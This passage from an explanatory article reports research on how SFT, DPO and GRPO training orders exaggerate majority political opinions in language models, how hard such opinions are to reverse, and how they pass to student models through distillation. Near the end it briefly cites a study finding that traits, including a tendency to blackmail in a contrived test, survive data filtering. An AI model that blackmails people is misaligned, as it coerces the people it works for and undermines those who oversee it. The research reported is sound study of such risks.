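On the trained questions, the two training orders that end in GRPO amplify the majority least. Swapping DPO and GRPO changes the average amplification by more than eight points, even though the labels have the same proportions. The pattern varies between models. For Qwen, GRPO directly after SFT gave the lowest amplification, between 1 and 3 points, but for the other two models it gave between 8 and 15 points.

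The new questions are a better test of preference knowledge, and the methods differ much less on them. The models moved towards the majority on these questions too, but not far enough to match the majority's share of the labels. DPO and GRPO, each applied directly after SFT, differ by about one point.

Amplification was weaker when Liu and colleagues trained and tested the models with written reasoning before each answer. Agreement stayed much closer to the share of labels but still rose with it, so reasoning didn't prevent the models from learning the opinions.

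### The majority's answer or the mix of answers

On the trained questions, DPO came closer to always giving the answer that most people prefer. The orders that end in GRPO came closer to reflecting the range of opinion, so which method did better depends on what the developer wants the model to learn. Those orders may better preserve disagreement between people, which would be an advantage for some uses, but GRPO didn't achieve this by finding opinions in the labels that DPO had missed.

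GRPO's reward doesn't favour a mix either. With 60% Democratic labels, the Democratic answer is rewarded 60% of the time and the Republican answer 40% of the time, so always giving the Democratic answer maximises the average reward. These runs had no KL penalty to discourage that. DPO's optimum is almost as one-sided. With $\beta = 0.1$, a model that starts from even odds should end at about 58 to 1 for the Democratic answer.

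Of the three methods, only SFT trains the model to give each answer as often as it appears in the data, because that is the best way to imitate the data. SFT still has a high amplification score, partly because the score counts only the model's most likely answer. A model that gave the Democratic answer a probability of 0.6 on every question would match the mix of labels perfectly, but its agreement score would be 1.

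Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using the probabilities of all the options. Amplification persisted on the trained questions, but it was lower for all five orders and fell most for SFT. They warn that the ranking of the orders may depend on the score used. So GRPO's advantage in reflecting the mix is clearest for a system that always outputs the model's most likely answer, and less certain for one that samples its answers.

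### Why a confident model gives GRPO little to learn from

Even if GRPO's reward favours the majority, the model does not move all the way to the majority's choice. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because the model's own samples become too alike. The model learns nothing from a group of responses with equal rewards, and when it is confident in one option, it will usually pick that option in all eight responses.

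If a model gives one of two options a probability of 99%, only about one group in 90 would contain both options at the experiments' sampling temperature of 0.7, which makes the likelier option even more common. A model that leans 60 to 40 would produce a mixed group about 97% of the time, so it would have far more to learn from.

DPO does seem to make models confident. The researchers measured confidence on a scale from 0, where all options are equally likely, to 1, where one option has all the probability. On a two-option question, giving one option 99% probability scores about 0.92. When the labels were evenly divided, confidence was below 0.25 after SFT alone, about 0.7 after SFT and DPO, and above 0.9 when GRPO followed DPO. Running DPO last avoids the problem of samples that all give the same answer, because each DPO pair contains both answers however confident the model is. That would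 explain why amplification was still high when DPO followed GRPO.

Chance could be part of the reason evenly divided labels make a model confident in one answer. If labels fall at random on the 25 wordings of a question, about four questions in ten will have a split of 15 to 10 or wider. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's optimum would turn such a split into odds of at least 58 to 1.

The explanation fits the results but is still a conjecture. A simple test would be to sample at a higher temperature during GRPO, so that even a confident model produces some mixed groups. If the explanation is right, GRPO after DPO should then exaggerate the majority more.

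### Changing an opinion that the model already has

If GRPO lacks contrasting answers to learn from, it should also have trouble reversing an opinion. To test this, Liu and colleagues took eleven Llama models whose leanings after SFT ranged from completely Republican to almost completely Democratic, and trained each one further on every mixture of labels.

A second round of SFT with evenly divided labels brought the most Republican model close to balance, and DPO did the same with 70% Democratic labels. GRPO left that model on the Republican side even when it rewarded only Democratic answers. GRPO changed the most Democratic model slightly more easily, but brought it only to a rough balance when it rewarded only Republican answers.

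GRPO after DPO generally preserved more of the starting opinion than the other setups did. No mixture in the GRPO stage could restore balance for four of the eleven Llama models, five of the Qwen models and eight of the OLMo models. With DPO or GRPO alone after SFT, at most two models of each kind failed to reach balance. The order of DPO and GRPO had a less consistent effect. When DPO came last, three Llama models and seven Qwen models failed, but every OLMo model reached balance.

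Two features of the design may exaggerate the differences. The models that went through both DPO and GRPO had two stages of training on the original opinion before the final stage, while the others had only one. SFT also used a learning rate 40 times as high as the other methods, which probably helped it overwrite earlier opinions. Still, GRPO's poor results are what one would expect from a method that can only reinforce answers the model gives.

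Even when a later stage reverses a model's opinion, the earlier opinion may be easy to restore. In one test, researchers halved the change that the final stage had made to the model's weights. In two-stage models that had switched from Republican to Democratic, 59% of the answers that had agreed with Democrats flipped back. In models that had been Republican after both stages, almost no answers flipped. Two models can therefore have the same agreement score but differ greatly in how easily their answers change.

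### What the multiple-choice answers measure

These models may not have learned opinions at all. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, the effect of the training labels usually reversed too, so a model trained on more Democratic answers then agreed with Democrats less often. It had apparently learned, at least in part, which option number to give, regardless of the view attached to it. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect of the labels, especially in models trained beyond SFT.

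Bhatia and colleagues used free-form answers, which avoid this problem, and they also found more movement under DPO than under online training when SFT had used WildChat. Their results were less favourable to DPO when SFT had used Alpaca. None of the models in either study's main experiments had more than 8 billion parameters, and larger models may connect an option more firmly to its meaning.

The GRPO stage also differs from most online preference training because it had no reward model. Liu and colleagues gave a response no reward if it chose the wrong option and between 0.7 and 1 if it chose the target, depending on how closely its text matched the target answer. The experiment therefore can't show whether a reward model would have generalised the groups' opinions to new questions better than DPO did. The labels for the two methods followed the same proportions of opinion but weren't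 identical, because DPO's stayed fixed throughout training while GRPO drew a new target each time a prompt came up.

### How opinions pass from one model to another

Developers often train a smaller model (the student) on data written by a larger one (the teacher), a process called distillation. Liu and colleagues tested whether a student picks up its teacher's opinions from data that doesn't mention those opinions.

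For each order of training stages, the researchers chose two Llama teachers with opposite leanings. They matched the teachers' agreement scores across the orders to within 0.1, so that no order had much more extreme teachers than another. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, which cover common sense, general knowledge and school maths. The researchers then trained three student models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on these answers. They measured transfer as the difference in agreement between students of the two teachers.

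The students leaned towards their teachers' opinions on both the trained and the new survey questions. Teachers trained with SFT and then GRPO passed on the most, and those trained with SFT and then DPO passed on the least. The teachers' agreement scores were similar, which suggests that online training with GRPO can change a model differently from DPO even when the resulting models give much the same survey answers.

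The effect was small, however. On the trained questions, the opposing teachers differed by an average of 62.8 points, while their students differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points. Some of the transfer may have come from a preference for certain option numbers. On the common-sense questions, whose options are numbered 1 and 2, two opposing teachers differed by up to 65 percentage points in how often they answered "1". Those teachers had trained with SFT and then GRPO, the order with the strongest transfer. But this preference can't explain all of the transfer, because students also picked up opinions from the general-knowledge questions, which use letters, and from the maths questions, which have no options.

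If opinions can pass through maths answers, removing objectionable examples from a dataset may not remove an unwanted trait. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, a follow-up to the Gemini post, reports that such filtering often works surprisingly badly. The team examined traits including negative emotion, confusion about dates and a tendency to blackmail in a highly contrived test.

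Distillation also complicates the finding that SFT sets most of a model's values. Models trained on WildChat became neutral because GPT-3.5 had written the dataset's answers, and OpenAI had already trained GPT-3.5 on human preferences. The new models learned that neutrality through SFT, but it may have come from GPT-3.5's reinforcement learning. Comparing a model before and after its own online stage would not detect this influence.
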